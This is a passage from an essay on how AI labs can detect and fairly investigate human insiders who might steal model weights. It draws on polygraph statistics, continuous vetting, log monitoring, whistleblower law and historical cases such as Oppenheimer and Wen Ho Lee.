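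The main problem is the low base rate. The National Research Council calculated that in a criminal case where half the suspects are guilty, a weaker test than this one could be correct for 81 percent of the people it flags. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, the same test would be correct for 0.4 percent of the people it flags.

The reviewers conceded that polygraphs might deter some people and prompt others to confess, as they had at Oak Ridge. They advised agencies that kept using polygraphs to treat a bad result only as a reason to investigate further, and warned that trusting the tests could lead agencies to relax other precautions. In 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs for screening without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

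### One spy in a lab of 1,000

Suppose an AI lab has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and uses a test as accurate as the one in the first half of the table. It has an 80 percent chance of flagging the spy and flags 16 percent of everyone else, or about 160 innocent people. The chance that any one flagged person is the spy is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 159.8) = 0.5 percent.

A lab could not sensibly restrict 160 engineers on those odds, and many of them could have a job at a rival within weeks.

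Combining different signals gives much better odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance that a spy shows it ÷ chance that an honest person shows it)

Before the test, the odds are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.16, or 5, to give 5 to 999. A second, independent signal of the same strength would multiply them by 5 again.

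| Signals the person shows | Chance the spy shows them all | Innocent people who show them all | Chance that such a person is the spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 160 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 64% | 26 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 51% | 4 | 11% |
| 4 | 41% | Fewer than 1 | 38% |

The second column shows that the lab becomes less likely to notice the spy as it requires more signals. If it requires four, it accuses almost nobody unfairly but has a less than 50% chance of noticing the spy.

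Signals are often not independent. A divorce can lead to debt, drinking and a bad polygraph result, and a lab that multiplied the weights of all three would count one misfortune three times. An employee may visit, call and send money to China because their elderly parents live there. Unless the lab checks whether one innocent explanation accounts for all the signals, it will make confident accusations against immigrants.

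A signal is more useful if honest people rarely show it. Suppose half of all thieves would copy restricted files to a personal account, while only one honest employee in 1,000 would. This signal raises the chance that an employee is a thief from 0.1 percent to 33 percent, almost as much as the four weak signals together. Labs should therefore spend more on noticing unusual handling of files than on judging character.

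Most companies can't use polygraphs to monitor employees, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even requesting a test. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites an estimate given to the Senate that, before the act, about 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences after wrongly failing a test. The act exempts government agencies, some drug companies and security firms, and, under strict conditions, employers investigating a specific loss. Federal agencies may also test some contractors' staff who do defense or intelligence work. Some security officers still recommend polygraphs for AI companies, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, but a lab that used them for routine screening would be breaking federal law.

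### Continuous vetting

In continuous vetting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background checks, checks people with security clearances against databases on arrests and warrants, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial transactions, credit and other public records. When a match appears, an analyst confirms that it concerns the right person and passes it to the office responsible for that person's clearance. The Pentagon had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, more than three million people, by October 2021.

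The system finds crimes and money problems years earlier than the old schedule would have. In one case the agency cites, it flagged a cleared person wanted for attempted murder more than five years before their next regular investigation. But no publicly known espionage case seems to have started with one of its alerts, and it is unlikely to flag a spy who has no criminal or financial problems.

The case of Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shows a gap in continuous vetting. He posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, after the Pentagon had finished enrolling people in the program. Colleagues had seen him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need for his job, and supervisors twice told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that several of them had failed to report the full details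 to security officials, and that a full report would probably have shortened the leak by months.

A private lab can buy a limited version of continuous vetting that sends alerts about court cases and some arrests, but it can't see suspicious-transaction reports or border records. California also forbids employers to act on most arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Asking staff to disclose outside jobs, investments and foreign payments once a year would give the lab more of the relevant information than these alerts.

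### Logs of computer use

Labs have better information about what their employees do at work. 虎嗅网 describes job advertisements for people with experience in several kinds of software, including tools that collect security logs from across the company, tools that detect sensitive data leaving it, and tools that learn each employee's normal behavior and flag sudden changes.

Logs help detect insiders only if someone reviews them. Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. The computer recorded the searches, but nobody examined them until after his arrest. Similarly, Google already had the records of Ding's uploads when it heard about his startup.

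Reviewing everything employees do is impractical, even with software. Suppose a program monitors 6,000 employees and raises one false alarm per employee every 200 working days. That is 30 false alarms a day, which would occupy about eight investigators full-time if each took two hours to resolve. When people change projects, work through the night before a deadline or prepare to go on leave, their activity looks abnormal. Coding agents make this worse because they can open thousands of files that the engineers using them never see. The logs should record whether a person or an agent opened each file.

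A lab can sharply reduce the number of alarms by monitoring only a few important actions, such as copying weights, uploading to personal accounts, connecting storage devices and searching projects outside one's own. This narrower monitoring is also easier to explain to staff. Anne Neuberger told AI Frontiers that the NSA's approach after Snowden was "extensive monitoring for anomalous activity", but the NSA's employees had accepted clearances and polygraphs before they started. Heavy monitoring may also backfire. In an experiment published in 2021 by the management researchers Chase Thiel, Julena Bonner and colleagues, people who were told they were under surveillance cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. Petty cheating on a paid task is very different from stealing model weights, but the result is a reason not to assume that more surveillance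 always improves behavior.

### Reliability programs for nuclear staff

Since the 1960s, the military's Personnel Reliability Program has monitored people who handle nuclear weapons. It looks for traitors and for anyone who might become dangerous through illness, drink, drugs or distress. Commanders review each person's conduct and medical condition, and colleagues must report worrying changes. In the 1970s and 1980s the program removed several thousand people a year, roughly 3 to 5 percent of those in it, for reasons such as drug use, drinking and poor attitude, though there is no way to tell how many of them would have caused an accident.

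The Energy Department had two programs of its own. One, according to the National Research Council, was meant to ensure that people assigned to work with nuclear explosives had no emotional, mental or physical incapacity that could threaten safety. In 2004 the department merged the two programs into the Human Reliability Program, which requires a clearance, yearly reviews by a supervisor and a doctor, a psychological assessment, and random drug and alcohol tests.

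The regulation's most useful rule for a lab lets a supervisor who is worried about someone take that person off sensitive work at once, as a precaution rather than a finding of unfitness. Removal is not in itself grounds for cutting pay or benefits. This makes it easier for colleagues to report a concern, since the report won't immediately cost a friend a salary. People in these programs still avoid doctors and counselors if they think asking for help will end their assignment.

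Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the US in 2001. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, as the sender, but he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, then studied whether everyone with access to the most dangerous germs and toxins should go through a similar national reliability program.

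In May 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity declined to recommend a national personnel reliability program for scientists who work with dangerous pathogens. It found too little evidence that such programs reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on research institutions. It also doubted that psychological tests could predict who would misuse a pathogen, and it feared that intrusive checks would drive scientists out of the field. The board preferred to strengthen the government's existing checks of these scientists against criminal and terrorism records, and to encourage laboratory leaders to create a culture in which people report troubling behavior.

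Ivins's own history, however, supports having a reliability program. Psychiatrists who later studied his medical records with a court's permission concluded that they contained disqualifying information, which the Army could have obtained before the attacks. The psychiatrists had the benefit of hindsight, but a reliability program would at least have required someone to check his records. In 2012 the government took a middle course by requiring suitability assessments, before and during access, only for people working with the few most dangerous agents.

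An AI lab would have a harder time than either. Federal disability law generally allows an employer to ask current staff medical questions only when they are job-related and necessary, so a lab could not require routine psychological evaluations of its engineers. It can copy the temporary removal with pay and the duty to report, and apply them to the small group with custody of the model weights.

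### The labs' counterintelligence hires

The AI companies hired many more people for this work in 2026. The figures below come from Revelio Labs, which tracks job data, and appear in Ma's article.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The staffing figures depend on how Revelio classifies job titles, and 虎嗅网 describes them as recruitment rather than completed hires, so they are better evidence of a trend than of each team's exact size. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk consultancy, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience.

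The work has also become more specialized. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at up to $500,000, to run months-long inquiries and check suppliers as well as staff. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own employees. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it expects people to keep applying under false identities, and that states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

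Investigators hired from government are used to subpoenas, wiretaps and secret databases, which companies don't have. The lab also needs to monitor them. Ames and Hanssen both worked in counterintelligence, which gave them access to other spies' cases and some warning of any investigation of them. An insider-risk analyst who can read everyone's messages is one of the best recruits a foreign intelligence service could find. A lab should log its investigators' searches and have people outside the security team read the logs.

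### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Monitoring can also expose people who are trying to report a danger. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration suspected that some of its scientists were leaking manufacturers' confidential data. The scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency installed software on five scientists' government laptops that captured their keystrokes and images of their screens. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the software had collected their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and the federal office that protects whistleblowers. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services later accepted that the agency had reason to worry about leaks, but faulted it for not first considering whether such broad surveillance was appropriate.

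AI labs have had a similar dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says a memo he sent to the board about weak security contributed to his dismissal in April 2024. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements kept staff from warning the public about risks. The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of those risks were not yet illegal.

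Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has filled part of that gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks are, broadly, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

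Other laws apply more widely. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. Federal securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal has much less protection. These laws also generally don't cover someone who goes straight to a journalist.

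A whistleblower gathering evidence can look exactly like a thief in a lab's logs. Both open files outside their usual work and copy them, perhaps late at night before resigning. Ding told Google's investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work. A lab can make the two easier to distinguish by letting staff deposit documents with an outside law firm or independent ombudsman, with a written promise that security won't see who did so. Honest employees then have little reason to send files to a personal account, so an alert that someone has done this is stronger evidence of theft.

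Monitoring should also be limited to movements of weights and code, and should never search for words such as "safety", "regulator" or "attorney". The reporting channel should run on systems that the security team can't read, and staff should know that they may use their own phones to contact it. If investigators come across a message to a regulator or a lawyer, they should stop reading and hand it to outside counsel, who can decide whether anything in it concerns theft. Before investigating someone who has recently reported a problem, the lab should get approval from a director who isn't involved in the complaint. A thief could file a report to gain this protection, so the approval should delay the inquiry by a day or two at most and never prevent the lab from blocking a transfer.

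The board can check whether the separation is working. Suppose security investigates 1 percent of staff each year and 20 people have used the reporting channel. If using the channel had no effect on who was investigated, the chance that three or more of those 20 would be investigated in a year is about one in 1,000. An outside auditor with both lists can make the comparison without showing either side the other's names.

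## Handling an employee who comes under suspicion

When monitoring identifies a suspect, an employer has to decide whether to keep watching that person or cut off their access, and whom to tell. The Army faced this choice in 1943 at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence's scientists were working to separate uranium-235.

### The suspects at Berkeley and Chicago

Late one night in March 1943, a scientist who called himself Joe went to the home of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organizer, and described experiments at the laboratory. According to an account the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted among charges nobody had proved in court, Nelson met the Soviet vice consul a few days later on the grounds of a San Francisco hospital and handed him an envelope or package. Army investigators concluded from the first name and a few details of Joe's background that he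 was Joseph Weinberg, one of Oppenheimer's students. In August, James Murray, the Army's security chief in the area, watched from the roof next door while Nelson sat at Weinberg's dining table with several laboratory employees.

Murray told Congress that the lead came from a "highly confidential informant". The source was probably a recording, since the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Weinberg* says the FBI illegally recorded the conversation with Nelson. Prosecutors could not have built an espionage case on an illegal recording, and they never brought one. In 1949 Weinberg denied under oath that he had ever met Nelson. The government charged him with perjury in 1952, and a jury acquitted him the next year, but he lost his professorship at the University of Minnesota anyway. It isn't clear how much he could have given away, because Klehr and Haynes write that the project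 had shut him out before he learned any secrets.

The case against Rossi Lomanitz, another of Oppenheimer's students, rested mostly on his politics and his friendship with Weinberg. Army counterintelligence had him drafted to keep him away from secret work. Lawrence wanted to keep him, and an Army security officer later testified that Lawrence "yelled and screamed louder than anybody else". Nobody charged Lomanitz with espionage either. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz*, the government indicted him for contempt of Congress in 1949 and lost the case in 1951. Fisk University had fired him by then. He did menial work for much of the 1950s and didn't get another academic job until 1962.

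There was far more evidence against Clarence Hiskey, the Chicago chemist. In 1944, after a tip, investigators saw him meet a man they later identified as Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer living in New York on false papers. An Army colonel told Congress that it was hard to move a scientist without a fuss, but someone noticed that Hiskey still held a reserve commission from college. An official had recommended revoking it a year earlier because of his politics. The Army used the commission to call him up on April 28, 1944, and sent him to the Yukon, where he "counted underwear", according to the colonel.

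The Army thought it could have court-martialed Hiskey, but it held back because a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb project. Officials also worried about upsetting the Soviet Union, then an ally, and about relying on evidence from break-ins and searches without warrants. Drafting a suspect avoided these problems and kept him where officers could watch him.

But the Army gave Hiskey notice. The day after his call-up he met Adams in Chicago, then flew to Cleveland and asked a colleague, John Chapin, to meet Adams in future. An undercover Army investigator sat next to him on the plane. On Hiskey's journey north, another agent searched his luggage and found a notebook with seven pages outlining the project, although the laboratory had told him to hand in his notes. Chapin later admitted that he had agreed to meet Adams, but said he lost his nerve and gave him nothing. Investigators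 knew about the meeting at the time and still left Chapin in charge of his chemical group until May 1945.

Watching Hiskey exposed Adams and Chapin, but it started too late to protect much information. Klehr and Haynes cite Soviet records showing that Moscow had received about 1,000 pages of material from Adams by June 1944, though some of it may have come from another source. The FBI then followed Adams for well over a year. By January 1945 he had realized that agents were watching him, evidently because they had broken into his hotel room. He disappeared in January 1946, on the day FBI headquarters approved an interview with him.

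The Army acted faster against Martin Kamen, the Berkeley chemist who discovered carbon-14. In July 1944 agents listened while he had dinner with two Soviet consular officials in San Francisco, and ten days later he had to resign. A project scientist who read the agents' notes said Kamen had revealed classified information. Even the House Un-American Activities Committee, which was usually quick to suspect people, found little evidence that he had done so deliberately. But the government had no lesser penalty for a talkative scientist than the one it used for suspected spies, and by 1948 it had refused him a passport three times.

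A lab can't draft a suspected engineer into the military, but it can move them to a harmless project without saying why. This is sensible for the few days it takes to secure the evidence. If the lab does nothing more, a thief keeps their job, or an honest person spends years under a suspicion they never get to answer.

### Suspensions at Fort Monmouth

The Army Signal Corps, which developed radar at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, had employed Julius Rosenberg and two engineers in his spy ring, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant. According to Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth*, Barr and Sarant were gone by 1942, and the Signal Corps fired Rosenberg as a security risk in 1945. When Senator Joseph McCarthy began looking for spies at Fort Monmouth in the fall of 1953, the spies the government knew about had been gone for at least eight years, and suspicion fell on people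 who had known them.

Security officers abruptly suspended 42 employees at Fort Monmouth, according to the introduction to McCarthy's closed hearings, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2003) published fifty years later. McCarthy got much of the credit and the blame, but Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace* reported that the Signal Corps had already suspended 33 people for its own reasons. In April 1954, 21 were still waiting for a decision. Another 24 had lost their clearances but kept their jobs, and a Yale instructor who had studied the cases said they formed a "leper colony", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly*.

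The grounds for suspension were often weak. According to InfoAge, employees at one of the fort's laboratories could be suspended for having attended the City College of New York, where Rosenberg had studied, or for associating with people who had. Allan Weisner, a 29-year-old physicist, was suspended three times over his father's loyalty and reinstated each time, according to his lawyer in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Physicist Reinstated by Army After Security Investigation*. The law also let the government suspend people without pay, so an employee could be ruined before anyone had decided the case.

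Army Secretary Robert Stevens said his department had found nothing relating to espionage. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *McCarthy's Conduct of Fort Monmouth Hearings Hit in Bar Report*, all but a handful of the 42 got their jobs back, and 38 of the 42 were Jews. Most City College students in Rosenberg's day were Jewish, so a search among his classmates was bound to produce a mostly Jewish list, whatever the security officers intended.

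If a lab discovers a thief, it should look at the thief's close collaborators, but it can check what they copied and whom they let in without suspending any of them. Once it has cleared someone, it should require new evidence before reopening the case, which the Army failed to do with Weisner.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953, while the Monmouth employees waited, William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In December, Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002) concludes that the administration was less worried about what Oppenheimer might do than about what McCarthy would say if it did nothing. On December 21, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer that he could give up his consulting contract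 quietly or fight. Oppenheimer had a day to decide and chose to fight.

Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before and during the war. Groves had known about nearly all of that when he ordered the clearance in 1943, and the commission had let the clearance stand in 1947. The charges also covered Oppenheimer's changing accounts of Haakon Chevalier's approach. They included his opposition in 1949 to a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which made a scientist's advice to his government part of a case about his reliability.

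On paper, Oppenheimer could answer the charges at any length, and his lawyers could call as many witnesses as they liked and cross-examine the hostile ones. The board heard more than thirty people over nearly four weeks in April and May 1954. But its three members had spent the week before the hearing with Roger Robb, the lawyer presenting the case against Oppenheimer, reading FBI files that the defense never saw. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's home telephone, and it sent reports of his talks with his lawyers to Strauss, who passed them to Robb. When the FBI agent in charge of the tap questioned whether it was proper, his superiors told him to carry on.

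Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, also made a mistake. In January the commission offered to speed up a clearance for him, but he declined unless two colleagues got one too. He changed his mind too late, and the defense had to leave the room four times while the board discussed classified matters.

The government did have a case against Oppenheimer. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to Boris Pash, the Army investigator, about Chevalier's approach, and he called what he had told Pash a "cock-and-bull story". An engineer at an AI lab who did the same today would probably lose access, and should. But by the 1954 hearing the lie was eleven years old, and Groves had dealt with it at the time. Just before the hearing, an FBI agent reported that the bureau had no substantial evidence of pro-communist activity by Oppenheimer since 1943.

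The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, while calling Oppenheimer a loyal citizen. The commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, then sent the commissioners his own recommendation, which Robb helped him write. It dropped the criticism of Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb, which might have angered scientists. Oppenheimer's lawyers had therefore been answering an argument that the government no longer made. Robb also rewrote the dissenting board member's opinion because the draft was so weak.

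On June 29 the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access. Three commissioners based their decision on defects of character, and a fourth, Thomas Murray, called him disloyal. Henry Smyth, the commission's only physicist, dissented, finding no sign that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret. Two weeks earlier the commission had published the hearing transcript, although the board had assured each witness that the commission would not release anything about the proceedings, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

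Nearly 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest over the Oppenheimer case. Many physicists stopped speaking to Edward Teller, who had testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better than Oppenheimer's. There is no good evidence that large numbers left weapons work, so the damage was mainly to trust and to scientists' willingness to give unwelcome advice.

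In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision, citing a flawed process that had broken the commission's own rules.

The physicist Isidor Rabi said at the hearing that the government had had a simpler choice, because Oppenheimer was only a consultant and "if you don't want to consult the guy ...". Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the day after the commission's decision. An employer that only wants to stop using someone's advice can let their contract end without accusing them of anything.

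### Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 American intelligence obtained a Chinese document that described features of the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The Energy Department began an inquiry into who could have leaked them. It concentrated on Los Alamos, although the information had also gone to other laboratories, contractors and military offices. It looked for staff who had worked on such designs and visited China, and settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who wrote computer codes for simulating weapons, and his wife. The FBI took over in 1996 and started from that conclusion.

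Each time investigators narrow a search, they take a chance that they have left out the culprit, and the chances multiply. Suppose a leak could equally well have come from any of three organizations, and there is an even chance that the culprit had visited the rival country. If ten people at one of the organizations made such a visit, the chance that any particular one of them is the culprit is

1/3 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1.7 percent.

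An investigator who forgets the first two steps will think it is 10 percent.

Lee did have a suspicious history. In 1982 he had telephoned a scientist who was under investigation for espionage, and at first he denied it to the FBI. But the bureau neither proved the case nor dropped it. The Justice Department refused to seek a secret surveillance warrant in 1997, and agents did not search Lee's office computer until 1999, though he had signed a form consenting to monitoring. The FBI had originally wanted him left in place to avoid alerting him. In the fall of 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department that the investigation was no longer a reason to keep him there, but Lee kept his access for more than another year.

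When the laboratory finally moved Lee out of the weapons division in December 1998, it did not freeze all his computer accounts, and over the next two months he deleted files. In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen warhead secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the laboratory fired Lee on the orders of Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, and his name was in the news. Investigators found only then that he had copied a huge quantity of weapons codes and data onto portable tapes, several of which were missing.

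That December a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. None accused him of passing secrets to China, but some carried a possible life sentence. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, most of it in solitary confinement, and wore shackles even when he exercised. The government said the restrictions were necessary to stop him from sending a message about the tapes. In August 2000, an FBI agent admitted that he had given mistaken testimony at the first bail hearing that made Lee appear deceitful toward a colleague.

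In September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defense information, and the government dropped the other 58. The judge, James Parker, sentenced him to the time he had already served and apologized for "the unfair manner you were held in custody by the executive branch". Parker said the officials responsible had embarrassed the nation. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his claim that officials had leaked private information about him.

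Attorney General Janet Reno refused to apologize. She and Freeh told the Senate that they could have proved every count and had accepted the plea because it obliged Lee to explain under oath what he had done with the tapes. He said he had thrown them away. Their concern about the tapes was reasonable, because no legitimate purpose required putting those codes on portable tapes, and Lee never gave a fully convincing reason for doing it.

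Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, said Wen Ho Lee's ethnicity was a major reason for the focus on him. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who reviewed the case for Attorney General Janet Reno, rejected that explanation but faulted nearly every other part of the case, including the Energy Department's inquiry and the FBI's failure to question it. The same dispute about motive recurred over the China Initiative. Whatever the motive, investigators spent three years on a leak they could not connect to Lee and missed the copying he had actually done.

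### What the accused may see and contest

By Lee's time, a cleared employee who lost access had rights that were not guaranteed in 1953, when William Greene lost his job because of the Navy's objections. The next work Greene could find paid about a quarter of his old salary. In *Greene v. McElroy*, Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures a person on the basis of disputed facts, it must show that person the evidence "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". But the Court ruled only that nobody had authorized the Defense Department's procedure, and left open whether the Constitution requires this in clearance cases. Justice Tom Clark dissented, arguing that no one has a right to see military secrets.

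Executive Order 10865 filled a gap in authority, and Eisenhower decided how much protection to give employees. The order promised contractors' employees a statement of reasons and a hearing, but the statement need only be as detailed as national security permits. The government can use a statement from a secret intelligence source without producing the source if the department head certifies that the source is reliable and that disclosure would do substantial harm. A department head can also skip the whole procedure by personally finding that it would endanger national security.

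In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court limited outside review of clearance decisions. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of old criminal convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Court held, five to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not decide whether Egan was a risk. It said that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

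| | Contractor's employee with a clearance | Federal employee with a clearance | Employee of a private lab in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes, within security limits | Yes, within security limits | Not required |
| Chance to reply | In writing and at a hearing | In writing and in person | Not required |
| Questioning witnesses | Yes, except some secret sources | Generally no | Not required |
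| Who reviews the decision | Defense Department judges and an appeal board | A panel inside the agency | Nobody, unless the employee sues |

The last column describes most people at AI labs. California law presumes that either side can end a job at any time, for any lawful reason. A fired employee can sue over discrimination, retaliation or a broken contract, but has to find out the reason first. If a contract promises dismissal only for good cause, a fair procedure also protects the company. The state's Supreme Court held in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) that such an employer need not prove misconduct to a jury. It needs a reasoned, good-faith conclusion after an adequate investigation, in which the employee learned of the accusation and had a chance to respond.

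### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows what happens when nobody independent settles the facts. The press reported that the company had fired him for allegedly leaking information. In his own account, which he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June, he said that he had shared his memo about weak security with some board members after a security incident in 2023, and that the company had given him a formal warning.

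Aschenbrenner said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said someone at the company told him the security memo was why he was being fired instead of warned again.

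OpenAI denies that his concerns were the reason and disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. It has not published the document or its findings.

Both sides could be sincere. Aschenbrenner did send a company document to outsiders, which many employers would punish. But a manager who was already angry about the memo might have judged the document more harshly than a stranger would. A reviewer from outside the company could have read the document in an afternoon, decided whether it contained secrets, and compared the penalty with what others had received for similar conduct. Without such a review, anyone at OpenAI who was thinking of reporting a security problem had to guess whether Aschenbrenner had been fired for reporting one.

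### A procedure for a lab

Suppose an alert shows 30 gigabytes going from a restricted directory to an outside storage account under the login of an engineer named Moreau. Moreau may have stolen the data, but the transfer may also have been made by a coding agent, a badly configured backup, or an intruder with Moreau's password.

Security should block the transfer at once. Before anyone talks to Moreau, it should save the logs, the badge records and a full copy of the laptop, and write down who handles each of them. The investigator should keep evidence of innocence as carefully as the rest. Only a few people need to know at this stage, such as the head of security, the company's lawyer and one senior executive. Moreau's manager should not be told, because managers sometimes warn the employee, take sides or hold a grudge.

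The lab next decides whether to watch the employee or cut off access. If there is a one-in-ten chance that Moreau is a thief, and a thief with live access has a 5 percent chance each day of taking something worth $500 million, then leaving the access open costs an expected $2.5 million a day. A day's paid leave for an engineer earning $500,000 costs about $2,000. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand for leaving the access open to be cheaper. Watching makes sense only if the lab can prevent the loss in the meantime, for example by blocking every route out for the valuable files. OpenAI could wait for whoever had planted the conference-room recorder because it had already found the device.

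When the lab pauses access, it should close every account and collect every device within the same hour, because Lee used his remaining accounts to delete files. Moreau should keep full pay, benefits and stock vesting, and the lab should say in writing that the pause is a precaution, not a finding. Colleagues need to know only that Moreau is on leave.

The lab should decide in advance when it will call the FBI, so that staff don't have to debate the potential embarrassment during a crisis. It should call when there is good evidence that weights or important secrets have gone somewhere unauthorized, or any credible sign that a foreign government is involved. It should call before interviewing the employee, because an interview would alert the suspect and anyone behind the suspect, as a clumsy break-in alerted Adams.

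Calling the FBI has drawbacks. Company investigators can generally search the company's own systems without a warrant, but if they start searching at the FBI's direction, a court may treat them as government agents. Lawyers should therefore keep the company's investigation separate from the FBI's. If the FBI asks the lab to leave someone in place, the lab should get the request in writing, with an end date, and protect the weights regardless. The FBI may also decline the case, or say nothing for months. The lab still has to decide for itself what to do about Moreau's job, based on evidence it can show.

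If there is no reason to wait for the FBI, the lab should give Moreau a written account of the transfer and the relevant logs within two days, then hold an interview with a lawyer present. The lab can withhold a colleague's name if it fears retaliation, but it should disclose what the colleague alleged. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so the interviewer shouldn't record the interview secretly.

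The reviewer should come from outside both security and Moreau's chain of command. A retired judge or an outside lawyer would do, with an engineer to explain the logs. To avoid what happened to Oppenheimer, the investigator should never brief the reviewer alone, and Moreau should be able to answer anything the reviewer reads. Ten working days is long enough for most cases, and that much leave would cost about $20,000 at Moreau's salary.

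The reviewer should dismiss Moreau for theft only on evidence that Moreau probably did it. A serious doubt can be enough to take away custody of the weights, because other work is available and the loss to Moreau is smaller than dismissal would be. Carelessness, which seems to have been Kamen's offense, usually calls for a warning and narrower access.

The company should give written reasons for its decision and should not be allowed to substitute different ones later, as Nichols did. If a faulty backup made the transfer, Moreau gets the access back the same day, the file records that Moreau was cleared, and the manager tells the team that Moreau did nothing wrong.
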